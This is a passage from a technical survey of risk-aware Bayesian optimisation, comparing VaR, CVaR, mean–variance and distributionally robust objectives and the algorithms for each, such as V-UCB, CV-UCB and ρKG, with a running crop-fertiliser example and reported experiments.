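V-UCB needs much less computation because it computes the bounds for one design, sorts them and takes a quantile. It does not have to simulate how the model would change after a test.

Whether the difference matters depends on how long a real test takes. Cakmak and colleagues compared total run times on two problems, and ρKG^apx finished sooner than every standard method they tried, even when a single test took only a few minutes. The full ρKG was too slow on the harder problem unless each test took longer than that.

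### Experiments with the knowledge gradient

Cakmak and colleagues used four test problems. The levels below refer to the lower tail of the payoff:

| Problem | Design variables | Environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Branin functions | 2 | 12 combinations | VaR and CVaR at 0.3 |
| Polynomial | 4 | 3 continuous variables | CVaR at 0.25 |
| Share portfolio | 3 | 2 continuous variables | VaR at 0.2 |
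| COVID-19 testing | 2 | 27 combinations | CVaR at 0.1 |

In the COVID-19 problem, three populations of 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 people share 10,000 tests a day, and the aim is to keep infections low over two weeks. The unknown environment is the share of each population already infected. In the portfolio problem, the designer tunes a trading strategy without knowing the cost of borrowing or the gap between buying and selling prices. One run of the trading simulator takes about three minutes, so the comparison used a statistical model fitted to 3,000 runs.

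The alternatives were expected improvement, the ordinary knowledge gradient and two other standard methods. These model the score directly, so they needed 8 to 12 tests to get one value of it. The standard methods had 100 runs per problem, ρKG^apx had 50, and ρKG had 30 on every problem except COVID-19, where it had none. On every problem, the new methods matched or beat all the standard ones with less than half as many tests.

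Much of this gain seems to come from modelling $f(x, w)$ rather than from the elaborate choice of tests. Cakmak and colleagues also tried picking pairs at random, fitting the same model of $f$, and recommending the design with the best expected score. This did about as well as the standard methods, and much better than picking designs at random and measuring the score directly. A grower with cheap trials could therefore get much of the benefit without using a knowledge gradient.

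### Experiments with V-UCB

Nguyen and colleagues compared V-UCB with ρKG^apx, running each experiment 10 times. Four artificial problems each had two or three inputs in total and used $\alpha = 0.1$. With 64 or 100 possible environments, V-UCB with a randomly chosen lacing value matched ρKG^apx on two problems and did better on the other two. Choosing the most probable lacing value improved the results. V-UCB also did better than ρKG^apx when the environment was continuous.

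They then used two more realistic problems. One was the portfolio problem, with 100 equally likely environments and $\alpha = 0.2$. In the other, a simulated robot pushes an object towards a target. The designer chooses the robot's position and how long it pushes, but a random error shifts the position to one of 64 nearby points. V-UCB outperformed ρKG^apx on both.

The experiments show that V-UCB can do at least as well with much less computation, but some of the experimental choices favoured it. In the artificial problems with finitely many environments, Nguyen and colleagues gave most environments very low probabilities to highlight the advantage of picking probable lacing values. The advantage was smaller in the robot problem, where the probabilities were more even. For continuous environments, both methods used only 10 samples of $w$ at a time, whereas Cakmak and colleagues had used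 40 in their own continuous problems. An estimate of the 10% quantile from 10 samples depends on the lowest one or two, although V-UCB reduced this problem by drawing new samples at every training step. V-UCB used a smaller $\beta$ than the theorem requires, so the guarantee does not cover these runs.

### Small alpha and continuous weather

With finitely many environments, the program can compute a VaR exactly by sorting. With continuous weather, it has to estimate the VaR from samples, which is difficult when $\alpha$ is small because few samples fall in the tail. The true level of the $\alpha$-quantile estimated from $L$ samples has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/L}$. To keep this within a tenth of $\alpha$, the program needs 900 samples at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 9,900 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

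These samples require computing time but no trials, and the program needs them for every design it considers. ρKG needs even more computation because it draws whole functions across all the sampled environments at once. This work grows with the cube of the number of samples, $L$, so 9,900 samples would take about a trillion operations for each updated model.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid sorting by using the pinball loss, a standard tool for estimating quantiles. For a guess $\nu$ and a sampled payoff $y$, the loss is

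$$\alpha\,(y - \nu) \text{ if } y \ge \nu, \qquad (1-\alpha)\,(\nu - y) \text{ if } y < \nu.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, a guess that is too high by 1 has a loss of 0.9, while a guess that is too low by 1 has a loss of 0.1. A small increase in the guess reduces the loss for every payoff above it, at a rate of $\alpha$, and increases the loss for every payoff below it, at a rate of $1-\alpha$. The two effects balance when a share $\alpha$ of the payoffs is below the guess, so the guess with the lowest average loss is the VaR. For design B from the earlier table, the average loss at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.82 for a guess of 5, 0.77 for 6 and 1.17 for 7, so it is lowest at 6, which is B's VaR.

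Because the loss in this form of VaR is an average, the program can improve its guess gradually using small random batches of weather conditions, without sorting a large sample. In V-UCB, the payoffs $y$ are the upper bounds $u(x, w)$.

That gives the VaR of one design, but step 2 of V-UCB needs the design with the highest VaR. Nguyen and colleagues use the same loss to train a small neural network that predicts the VaR of all designs close to the current one, so nearby designs share samples. The program then moves to designs with a higher predicted VaR and retrains the network whenever the search leaves the region where the predictions are reliable. Training still needs many batches when $\alpha = 0.01$, because only about one sample in a hundred falls below the quantile.

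The search for a lacing value also changes. The program can't check every $w$, so it minimises the total amount by which $w$ fails the two conditions in the definition. This total is zero exactly when $w$ is a lacing value, and among lacing values the program looks for the one with the highest probability density.

### The tail objection

All of these methods can find the design with the highest VaR, but that design may be dangerous. Design B has payoffs of −10 with probability 0.05, 6 with probability 0.45 and 7 with probability 0.50. Now suppose that its worst payoff is −1,000 instead of −10:

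| Worst payoff of B | VaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.1 | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | −2 | 5.7 |
| −1,000 | 6 | −497 | −43.8 |

B's VaR at 0.1 stays at 6, so B still ranks first, ahead of A, which always earns 5. A grower who followed this ranking would lose 43.8 a season on average. Nguyen, Dai and colleagues give the same warning for investments in *Optimizing Conditional Value-At-Risk of Black-Box Functions*, which appeared later in 2021. A portfolio can have a positive VaR and still lose money on average, because VaR ignores its rare large losses.

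The problem is worse in optimisation than in reporting. A bank that reports the VaR of its existing investments may overlook a large loss. An optimiser compares thousands of designs and will select one with a slightly better payoff at the boundary, however large its losses in the worst tenth of outcomes. In the table, it rejects the safer A for a gain of 1.

### Adding risks together

Another criticism of VaR is that it can violate subadditivity, which requires the risk of two positions held together to be no more than the sum of their separate risks. For payoffs, this means that the score of the combined payoff must be at least the sum of the separate scores. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) lists subadditivity among four properties that a measure of risk should have, and calls measures with all four "coherent". VaR has the other three, which are the monotonicity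 and shift properties, restated for losses, and the property that doubling every position doubles the risk.

Maximising the VaR of each part of a business separately can leave the whole business with a much lower VaR than it could have had. Suppose a company owns three farms with independent weather, and each manager plants the design with the highest VaR at 0.1. All three choose B, and their VaRs of 6 add up to 18. But the chance that at least one farm loses 10 is 14%, above the 10% threshold, so the VaR of the company's total payoff is only 3, less than that of a single farm. If all three had planted A, the company would have earned 15 every season, so its VaR would have been 15.

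*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* warns that readers may think VaR is always subadditive, because textbooks often illustrate it with normally distributed returns, for which it is. Subadditivity fails in the farm example because the probability of a large loss is just below the threshold for one farm but above it for three. *Expected Shortfall* takes the strictest view, arguing that a measure without subadditivity should not count as a measure of risk.

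That seems too strong for a grower with one field, who has nothing to add up. It is a serious objection for a company with several farms, or for a manufacturer with different teams designing parts of the same product. Such a company can avoid the problem by optimising the VaR of its total payoff, taken as $f$, but then it has to choose all the designs together.

### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR at level $\alpha$ answers both objections by averaging the payoffs in the tail:

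$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_{a}(x)\,da.$$

For design B at 0.1, the payoff is −10 in half of the worst tenth and 6 in the other half, so the CVaR is −2. If the worst payoff were −1,000 instead, the CVaR would be −497. Many papers instead define CVaR as the average of all payoffs that are at most the VaR. The two definitions agree when the payoff varies continuously, but not in a table like this one. B's payoff is at most 6 with probability 0.5, and the average over those outcomes is 4.4. That figure is far too optimistic for the worst tenth, so the integral is the safer definition.

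As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst case. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the average over all levels, which is the expectation. Raising $\alpha$ therefore takes CVaR from the worst case to the expectation, whereas it takes VaR from the worst case to the best case. Here are the scores for the four designs, with the original payoff of −10 for B:

| Level $\alpha$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
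| 0.05 | **5** | −10 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | **5** | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | **5** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.4 | **6** | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.7 | **7** | 4.8 |

A wins at levels below 1/3 and C wins above that. B, which wins under VaR at 0.1, and D, which wins under the best case, do not win at any level.

CVaR is also subadditive. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) credits Acerbi and Tasche with proving that CVaR has all four properties. For the three farms, the separate CVaRs at 0.1 add up to −6, while the CVaR of the total is about 1.5, so spreading the risk across farms improves the score, as it should.

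In finance, CVaR is also easier to optimise than VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) showed how to find the portfolio with the lowest CVaR, often by linear programming, which is fast and reliable. VaR computed from scenarios has many local optima, according to the talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*. CVaR's advantage mostly disappears in Bayesian optimisation because it depends on the payoff having a simple known form, such as a weighted sum of returns, and a black-box $f$ can have many local optima under any score.

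### CV-UCB

To optimise CVaR, an algorithm needs to learn about the whole tail rather than one boundary. CV-UCB, the main algorithm in the CVaR paper by Nguyen and colleagues, does this by treating CVaR as an average of VaRs:

1. Choose the design $x_t$ with the highest CVaR of its upper bounds.
2. Among all levels up to $\alpha$, find the level $\alpha_t$ at which the interval for the VaR of $x_t$ is widest.
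3. Test $x_t$ at a lacing value for level $\alpha_t$, and choose the most probable one if there are several.

The width of the CVaR interval is the average of the widths of the VaR intervals, so it is at most the width of the widest VaR interval. The interval for $f$ at the lacing value is at least as wide as that widest VaR interval. The regret of each round is therefore at most $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t, w_t)$, and the total regret has the same bound as for V-UCB.

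For the dose with three kinds of weather, the VaR is between 1 and 6 at levels up to 0.05, and between 4 and 6 at levels from 0.05 to 0.1. The VaR interval is wider at the lower levels, where the only lacing value is $w_1$, whose interval is 1 to 8. CV-UCB therefore tests in $w_1$, the rare weather with a probability of 0.05, while V-UCB tests in $w_2$. The rare weather can't change the VaR at 0.1, but it accounts for half of the CVaR.

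Nguyen and colleagues also propose CV-TS, which draws a random function from the model and chooses the design with the highest CVaR under that function. CV-TS suits tests that can run in parallel, because it can draw several functions and choose a different design to test for each.

They compared both algorithms with ρKG^apx on seven problems, with 10 runs each. On three of the four artificial problems, which used $\alpha = 0.1$, CV-UCB matched ρKG^apx once and beat it twice. The realistic problems were the portfolio, the pushing robot and a yacht hull. In the yacht problem, the designer chooses five measurements of the hull to reduce its resistance in water, and the uncontrolled input is the Froude number, which depends on the yacht's speed. CV-UCB reached a lower regret than ρKG^apx on the yacht and portfolio problems. On the robot problem, it reached about the same regret sooner.

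CV-TS did worse than the others with one test per round and often did best with three. But the comparison counts rounds, so CV-TS gets three times as much data when it runs three tests per round. The result is useful to someone who can run three simulations at once, but it doesn't show that CV-TS makes better use of each test.

### When the model of the tail is wrong

Earlier guarantees for CVaR all assume that the designer knows the right kernel and length scales. In October 2026, Margraf and colleagues published the first algorithm for CVaR with a regret guarantee that drops this assumption. They show why the assumption matters using a loss that is unusually high in one narrow range of $w$. A model with a length scale of 0.04 captures this range, but one with a length scale of 3 smooths it away, and the recommended design is then one of the worst available.

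The usual method is to choose the length scale that makes the observed data most likely. This can fail for CVaR because most of the data come from ordinary conditions, where an overly smooth model fits very well, and the few conditions that determine the CVaR have little influence on the choice.

Their algorithm, HE-CV-UCB, starts with a finite list of candidate models. Translated from losses to payoffs, each round works as follows:

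1. Find the design and the model that together give the highest upper bound on CVaR.
2. For that design, find the model that gives the lowest lower bound.
3. Test the design in the environment where the upper bound of the first model exceeds the lower bound of the second by the most.
4. Compare the result with the predictions of both models. Discard a model if its accumulated errors are larger than measurement noise and its own confidence intervals can explain.

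Step 3 chooses test conditions where the models differ. If the models match for ordinary weather, these conditions are in the tail. At the end, the algorithm recommends the tested design whose lowest CVaR across the surviving models is highest. If one of the candidate models is correct, the regret bound is the CV-UCB bound multiplied by the number of candidates.

In a small test with one correct model and two that were too smooth, the algorithm discarded the wrong models after medians of 4 and 13 rounds. On the loss with the narrow range, it reached almost zero regret over 10 runs, while averaging the models by likelihood got stuck at a regret of about 1.

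Margraf and colleagues also tried three realistic problems, with candidate models fitted to related tasks. One was a chemical reactor that can overheat. The candidates came from reactors of other sizes, and models from smaller reactors underestimate the danger because a large reactor is harder to cool. HE-CV-UCB ended with the lowest regret on this problem. It also did best at tuning a program that solves logic problems, a few of which take far longer than the rest. On the robot problem, the models from related tasks were all fairly good, and HE-CV-UCB only matched the best alternative, while CV-TS with a single model fitted from scratch did better. The extra work therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the tail is hard to learn from the available tests.

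### In defence of VaR

The same results support an argument for VaR, because CVaR depends on the most extreme payoffs, which the designer usually knows least about. If the grower knows only that B's worst payoff is somewhere between −10 and −1,000, its CVaR at 0.1 could be anything from −2 to −497, but its VaR is 6 regardless.

Estimates from records have the same problem. Suppose a grower plants the original B for 20 seasons and estimates VaR and CVaR from the payoffs. The driest weather has a 36% chance of never occurring, a 38% chance of occurring once and a 26% chance of occurring more than once. The estimated CVaR is correct, at −2, only if the driest weather occurs exactly once. It is 6 if that weather never occurs and −10 if it occurs more than once. The estimated VaR is correct in the first two cases, which have a combined probability of 74%. For payoffs with very heavy lower tails,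 CVaR can be minus infinity for every design, while VaR remains finite.

This argument is strongest when the extreme values are unreliable and losses are limited. A simulator may give absurd results under conditions it was never built for, and a score that ignores those results can help. Crop yields can't fall below zero, so a dose with a VaR of 6 tonnes has a CVaR between 0 and 6, but profits have no such limit. VaR gives the same score whether the worst loss is 10 or 1,000, and if the grower can go bankrupt, not knowing the size of that loss is a reason for more caution.

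Optimising VaR also requires some protection against a badly fitted model. If the hidden bad conditions have a total probability above $\alpha$, a model that misses them will overestimate the VaR as well as the CVaR.

A grower who prefers VaR can still check for disasters before planting. V-UCB is unlikely to test much in rare weather, so the model's predictions for the recommended dose may be very uncertain there. A few extra trials of that dose in the most extreme conditions would show whether its worst payoff is closer to −10 or to −1,000.

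## What if the environment cannot be set in tests, or its probabilities are wrong?

V-UCB chooses the weather for each test and assumes the weather probabilities are known. But a grower with no indoor plot has to test in whatever weather comes, and one with short weather records may have the probabilities wrong.

### Testing in whatever weather arrives

For the expectation, the uncontrollable setting costs little. The interval for a dose's average yield has width $2\sqrt{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma(x,w)]$, so only the model's average uncertainty over the weather matters. If the test weather comes from the same distribution, the variance at the tested pair is on average

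$$\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma^2(x_t,w)] \ge \big(\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma(x_t,w)]\big)^2.$$

So the model still learns a lot, on average, in rounds where the possible regret is large, and the information gain limits total regret as before. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this bound that holds with high probability. With an information gain of 10 and a failure probability of 0.1, the paper's bound for random weather is about 2.8 times its bound for chosen weather.

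The worst case, the best case, VaR and CVaR can depend on just a few environments. For these scores, the general proof relies on testing each dose in the weather where the model is most uncertain. If the rarest weather has probability $p$, a random season has that most uncertain weather with probability at least $p$. The average variance at the tested pair is then at least $p$ times the largest variance, and the regret bound grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{p}$. For $p = 0.05$, the bound is about 4.5 times as high, and the same guarantee requires 20 times as many tests.

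V-UCB, like the algorithm of Inatsu, can keep its rule for choosing $x_t$ and leave $w_t$ to the environment. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a random $w_t$ is rarely a lacing value, which is a value whose interval for $f$ contains the whole interval for the VaR. A lacing value must have a lower bound no higher than the VaR of the lower bounds. When $w$ is continuous, the values that meet this condition typically have total probability $\alpha$, so the chance of drawing a lacing value is at most $\alpha$.

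At $\alpha = 0.1$, the grower needs 29 independent seasons for a 95% chance of at least one useful draw, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ the grower needs 299. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing many environments for each design. This is feasible for quick experiments in a laboratory whose conditions vary, but a grower gets only one season a year, and neighbouring fields share the same weather, so they do not provide independent draws.

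With a short list of environments, the chance can be higher than $\alpha$. In the earlier example of a dose with three kinds of weather, both $w_1$ and $w_2$ are lacing values at $\alpha = 0.1$, and their probabilities total 0.65. Data from moderately dry seasons also help the model predict yields in droughts if yields vary smoothly with rainfall. The problem is most serious when bad results come from a narrow range of rare conditions.

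### A separate design for each kind of weather

Some designers can observe the environment before choosing a design. A grower who measures soil moisture in spring can then choose that year's dose, and needs to know the best dose for each moisture level rather than a single dose for all levels.

Diessner, Wilson and Whalley (2024), in *On the development of a practical Bayesian optimisation algorithm for expensive experiments*, propose ENVBO for this problem. Each round has four steps:

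1. Measure the current environment $w_t$.
2. Fit one Gaussian process to all past pairs $(x, w)$ and their results.
3. Hold $w$ at the measured value and choose the $x$ with the highest acquisition value, for example the highest expected improvement.
4. Test that design and add the result to the data.

ENVBO starts from a single observation. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often starts with a batch of tests spread evenly over all the inputs, which would require control of $w$.

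The output is a rule that gives a design for each environment. For the table of designs A to D, the rule would be A in $w_1$, B in $w_2$, C in $w_3$ and $w_4$, and D in $w_5$. A grower with a perfect forecast gets the average of 8.95 by following this rule. This goal needs no robustness measure, because each design only has to work in the weather the grower chose it for.

Diessner and colleagues tested ENVBO on a simulated wind farm. The algorithm chose the positions of four turbines (eight design variables) while the wind direction varied at random. They compared it with two algorithms that optimised the layout for one fixed direction at a time. ENVBO found better layouts in all but one case and used a fraction of the evaluations, because it shared data across wind directions.

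The result is good evidence for sharing data, but turbines on a real wind farm stay in place when the wind changes direction, so a developer needs one layout with a high average over all directions. ENVBO's model could help to estimate that average, although its tests concentrate on layouts that each suit a particular direction.

### When nobody records the environment

If nobody records $w$, repeated tests of the same dose give different yields for no visible reason. The environment then looks like noise whose size depends on $x$, and the designer can only model the distribution of results at each $x$.

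One approach is to model the quantile directly. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Torossian and colleagues that does this with an asymmetric Laplace likelihood. For a candidate quantile $q(x)$, this likelihood makes the density of a result $y$ proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\text{pinball loss of } q(x) \text{ at } y \,/\, s\big),$$

where $s$ is a scale. The most likely $q$ is the one with the lowest pinball loss, so it estimates the VaR, as in V-UCB. The Gaussian process now describes $q$ instead of $f$. Because this likelihood isn't normal, the usual posterior formulas no longer apply, and Torossian and colleagues use a variational approximation, which replaces the exact posterior with a close match from a simpler family.

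Without a record of $w$, this kind of model can't separate the effect of the weather from measurement error. Suppose both are normally distributed, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The error then lowers the estimated VaR at 0.1 by 0.15 for a dose whose yield has a standard deviation of 1 due to the weather, and by 0.64 for a dose with the same yield in all weather. Measurement error therefore lowers the estimate most for the steadiest doses, which a cautious grower may want to find.

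### Mean minus variance

Another approach is to model the mean $m(x)$ and the variance $v(x)$ of the results and maximise

$$m(x) - \kappa\,v(x),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means more caution. Measurement error of constant size adds the same amount to every design's variance, so it doesn't change this ranking.

*Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (Che, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applies this objective to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a high reward. The design variables are the training algorithm's settings. The environment is the randomness of a training run, such as the program's initial state and the actions it happens to try. Some settings give a good program on average but fail badly in some runs.

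An earlier method, RAHBO, runs each setting a fixed number of times. It uses the average result and the sample variance as data for two Gaussian processes, one for $m$ and one for $v$. Che and colleagues adapt the number of runs:

1. Choose the setting with the highest upper bound on $m - \kappa v$, which combines a high value for the mean with a low one for the variance.
2. Run it at least twice and update both models.
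3. Find the highest lower bound on $m - \kappa v$ among the settings tested earlier.
4. If the new setting's upper bound is no higher than that, stop and choose another setting. Otherwise run it again, up to 20 times in total.

If two runs are enough to rule out a poor setting, this saves 18 runs compared with a fixed budget of 20.

Che and colleagues prove that the average regret per run still goes to zero when both information gains grow slowly enough. But their bound grows in proportion to the maximum number of repeats, so the theory does not show that adapting the number saves anything. The evidence that it does comes from experiments on 19 combinations of training algorithm and task. For each combination, they had trained 512 settings 50 times each in advance.

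The adaptive method ranked best overall. RAHBO did better with 20 runs per setting than with 2 on the Brax tasks, which simulate moving bodies, but better with 2 on the XLand tasks, which take place in small grid worlds. A user would not know beforehand which number to choose. Most of the adaptive method's poor results were on XLand, where few settings worked well.

One of the objective's two weaknesses, raised by Nguyen and colleagues, is that variance counts unusually good results as risk. For design D in the earlier table, raising the best payoff from 15 to 20 increases the mean from 4.8 to 5.8 but the variance from 28.0 to 52.4. With $\kappa = 0.1$, D's score falls from 2.0 to 0.6, although D is no worse in any environment. This weakness matters less when the results are roughly symmetric around the mean.

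The second weakness is that $\kappa$ depends on the units. If the grower measures profit in euros instead of hundreds of euros, the mean grows by a factor of 100 and the variance by a factor of 10,000. The grower then has to divide $\kappa$ by 100 to keep the same ranking.

### A small error in the probabilities

Recording the weather accurately doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Suppose that in the table of designs A to D, the true probability of the driest weather, $w_1$, is 0.12 instead of 0.05, and that of $w_3$ is 0.23 instead of 0.30. The scores become:

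| | Worst case | VaR at 0.1 | Expectation | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **5** | **5** | 5.00 | 5 |
| B | −10 | −10 | 4.58 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | **6.65** | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4.66 | **15** |

The VaR choice switches from B to A, because B's loss of 10 now has a probability above 0.1. The other three choices stay the same, and the expectation of C falls by only 0.35. C would still have the highest expectation even if the whole 0.30 moved from $w_3$ to $w_1$.

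An error of this size is easy to make. Weather with a true probability of 0.12 has a 29% chance of occurring at most once in 20 independent seasons, and a grower relying on those records would estimate its probability at 0.05 or less. A grower who maximised VaR using that estimate would plant B, which would average 4.58 a season, less than the 5 that A always earns.

### The lowest expectation over a set of distributions

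Distributionally robust optimisation deals with this kind of error. The designer lists all the distributions that seem possible, called an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, and scores each design by its lowest expectation over the set:

$$\max_x \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[f(x,w)].$$

Kirschner and colleagues trace the idea to a 1957 paper by Scarf on inventories and apply it to Bayesian optimisation. They describe it as a middle ground between the expectation and the worst case.

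Let $\mathcal{U}$ contain every distribution obtained by moving at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the original probability. For each of the four designs, the most harmful shift moves probability from the best payoffs to the worst one. C, for example, loses $8 - 3 = 5$ for each unit of probability moved, so its score is $7 - 5\varepsilon$ until it reaches its minimum of 3.

| $\varepsilon$ | A | B | C | D |
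|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.70 | **7.00** | 4.80 |
| 0.07 | 5 | 4.51 | **6.65** | 3.75 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 2.30 | **6.00** | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | **5** | −2.80 | 4.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | **5** | −10 | 3 | 0 |

The score is the expectation when $\varepsilon = 0$ and the worst case when $\varepsilon = 1$. The choice changes from C to A at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so a grower who thinks the probabilities are off by at most 0.2 in total can plant C without working out exactly how wrong they are.

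CVaR at level $\alpha$ is a special case, equal to the lowest expectation when $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that multiplies each probability by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of $w_1$ can rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and B's score is $0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 6 = -2$, the same as its CVaR.

Designers can protect the other scores in the same way. Inatsu takes the lowest value of any chosen measure over the ambiguity set, and bounds it by minimising the measure's lower bound and upper bound separately over that set. For a shift of at most $\varepsilon$, the lowest VaR at level $\alpha$ is the ordinary VaR at level $\alpha - \varepsilon$, or the worst case if $\varepsilon \ge \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.07$, the grower should use the VaR at level 0.03, which ranks A first.

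### Learning the robust choice

When $f$ is unknown, Kirschner and colleagues use an upper-confidence-bound rule:

1. Compute the upper bound $u(x,w)$ for every pair.
2. For each design, find the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ that gives the lowest average of $u$.
3. Choose the design for which this lowest average is highest.
4. In the simulator setting, test it in the weather where the model is most uncertain. In the uncontrollable setting, take the weather that comes.

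They measure how far apart two distributions are by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over a class of smooth functions. Moving probability from 20 to 21 degrees changes these averages less than moving the same amount from 20 to 35 degrees, so the MMD is smaller. With a finite list of environments, step 2 is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly, though longer lists take more time.

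The regret guarantee depends on how the designer gets data. In the simulator setting, the bound is $2\beta_T\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, which is of the same order as for ordinary GP-UCB. With uncontrollable weather, the bound has an extra term proportional to the sum of the set's radii over all rounds. If the radius never shrinks, the average regret may not fall to zero, because the tests might all take place in one kind of weather and the grower would never learn the yields in the others.

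The radius does shrink if the true distribution is fixed and the designer centres the set on the weather seen so far. After $t$ observations, the true distribution is within an MMD of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\Big(2 + \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big)$$

of the observed one, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The extra regret then grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average goes to zero.

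This radius is far too large for a grower with annual records. With 20 seasons and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.99. If the five kinds of weather are unrelated and the records match the original table, the ambiguity set includes a distribution that gives $w_1$ a probability of 0.93, so the score is almost the worst case. Reducing the radius to the size of the error in the example, a shift of 0.07 from $w_3$ to $w_1$, would take about 2,000 seasons. Hourly records would provide 2,000 observations in 12 weeks, although consecutive hours are not independent. A grower would do better to choose the radius by judgement and check how the best dose changes with it.

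Kirschner and colleagues tested the method on hourly wind-power data from 2013 and 2014. Each hour, a producer promises to deliver an amount of energy $x$, and the wind then generates an amount $w$. The producer earns 1 for each promised unit delivered and 0.1 for each surplus unit, and pays a penalty of 5 for each missing unit. The reference distribution came from the previous 48 hours of data.

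Even maximising the plain expectation leads to a cautious promise here. Promising one more unit gains 0.9 if there is enough wind generation to cover it and loses 5 if there isn't, so the best promise is the 15% quantile of generation. With 48 hours of data, that quantile depends on about the seven lowest values, and a small change in the wind can make it wrong. The distributionally robust method had almost no regret under its own objective. StableOpt, which optimises for the worst case, was too cautious to do well on either the distributionally robust objective or total revenue.

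### Continuous weather and ensembles

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (2025) removes the need for a finite list by using the Wasserstein distance. To find this distance between two distributions, multiply each amount of probability moved by how far it moves, add the results, and take the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. If a dose's yield changes by at most $L$ per degree, shifting the temperature distribution by a Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$ changes the dose's average yield by at most $\varepsilon L$. A bound like this can replace the search over distributions.

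Ramazyan and Derkach (2026), in *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation*, build on this work by replacing the single Gaussian process with four that use different kernels. They average the four means and the four standard deviations to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$. At each pair, they also compute a disagreement $d$, the largest value over the four models of

$$\sqrt{(\mu_m - \mu)^2 + (\sigma_m - \sigma)^2}.$$

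Their algorithm then tests the design with the highest average of $\mu + \beta\sigma + d/\sqrt{2}$ over the weather observed so far.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, they bound the cumulative regret by

$$2(4+\ell)\,\beta_T\sqrt{T\big(\gamma_T + 2\log(6/\delta)\big)},$$

where $\ell$ is a constant of at least 1 and $\gamma_T$ is the largest information gain among the four models. Because $\beta_T$ also grows with the information gain, the bound is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$. Ramazyan and Derkach present this as an improvement on the earlier method's bound, which they describe as growing in proportion to $T$. That description fits only the version by Kirschner and colleagues in which the radius never shrinks.

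The ensemble method mainly maximises an average while learning the distribution, with some protection against a badly chosen kernel. Despite its name, it doesn't give the protection in the table above. Its selection rule doesn't take a minimum over distributions, and it adds the disagreement between models, which encourages tests where they differ. Its regret is the gap in the ordinary expectation under the true distribution.

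The experiments covered nine problems, with 200 rounds and 10 runs each. The ensemble method had the best average rank of the nine methods, 2.0. A non-robust method, which uses a single model and maximises the average upper bound over the observed weather, came second at 2.6. The Wasserstein method averaged 4.0, the MMD method 6.8 and StableOpt 8.9. The ensemble's lead over the non-robust and Wasserstein methods was not statistically significant.

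These ranks suggest that a grower whose future weather will resemble the records gains little from an ambiguity set. They don't show that robustness is useless, because the comparison scored every method by its average under the true distribution, which also generated the weather in the tests. A method that guards against other distributions gives up some of that average by design.

### Asking how much error a design can tolerate

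Robust satisficing fixes an acceptable payoff $t$ instead of the size of the set. For errors in the design itself, such as those of the fertiliser spreader, Kinnunen and colleagues define the largest error that a design can tolerate as

$$r(x) = \sup\{r > 0 : f(x + \delta) \ge t \text{ for every } \|\delta\| < r\}.$$

This is the distance from $x$ to the nearest unacceptable design, so the best $x$ is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the acceptable region. It can be far from the design with the highest payoff. Each round of their algorithm works as follows:

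1. Draw a random function from the Gaussian process.
2. Find many points where that function equals $t$. These mark the boundary of the acceptable region.
3. Find the acceptable design that is furthest from the boundary, and record its position and its distance from the boundary.
4. Repeat this for several random functions, then run the test that should reveal the most about the best position and distance.

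To value a test in step 4, the algorithm supposes that one of the recorded answers is true. Every payoff inside that ball must then be at least $t$, which rules out the part of the model's prediction below $t$. If the model predicts a payoff of exactly $t$ at a point in the ball, and there is no measurement noise, this reduces the uncertainty (measured by entropy) by 0.69. If the prediction is two standard deviations above $t$, the reduction is only 0.08. The algorithm therefore tests mostly near the edge of the acceptable region and doesn't try to find out exactly how good the safe designs are.

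Kinnunen and colleagues report that their method did much better than robust and non-robust alternatives on artificial and real problems. But the designer must decide how to compare errors in different inputs. With a ball, an error of one gram of sugar in a cake recipe counts the same as an error of one degree in the oven temperature, unless the designer rescales them.

A grower can ask the same question about probabilities. Suppose the grower needs an average of at least 5.5. Based on the scores for shifts of up to $\varepsilon$, C meets this target as long as no more than 0.30 of the probability moves in the most harmful way, while B fails after a shift of just over 0.01. A and D miss it even with the original probabilities. If an average of 5 is enough, A is the safest choice because it earns 5 under every distribution.

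## How much is lost by optimising a different objective from the one that counts?

A grower may optimise one score while caring about another, perhaps because the software offers only the expectation or because nobody has estimated the probabilities. The payoffs of designs A to D are known, so the resulting loss is easy to calculate.

### The loss table

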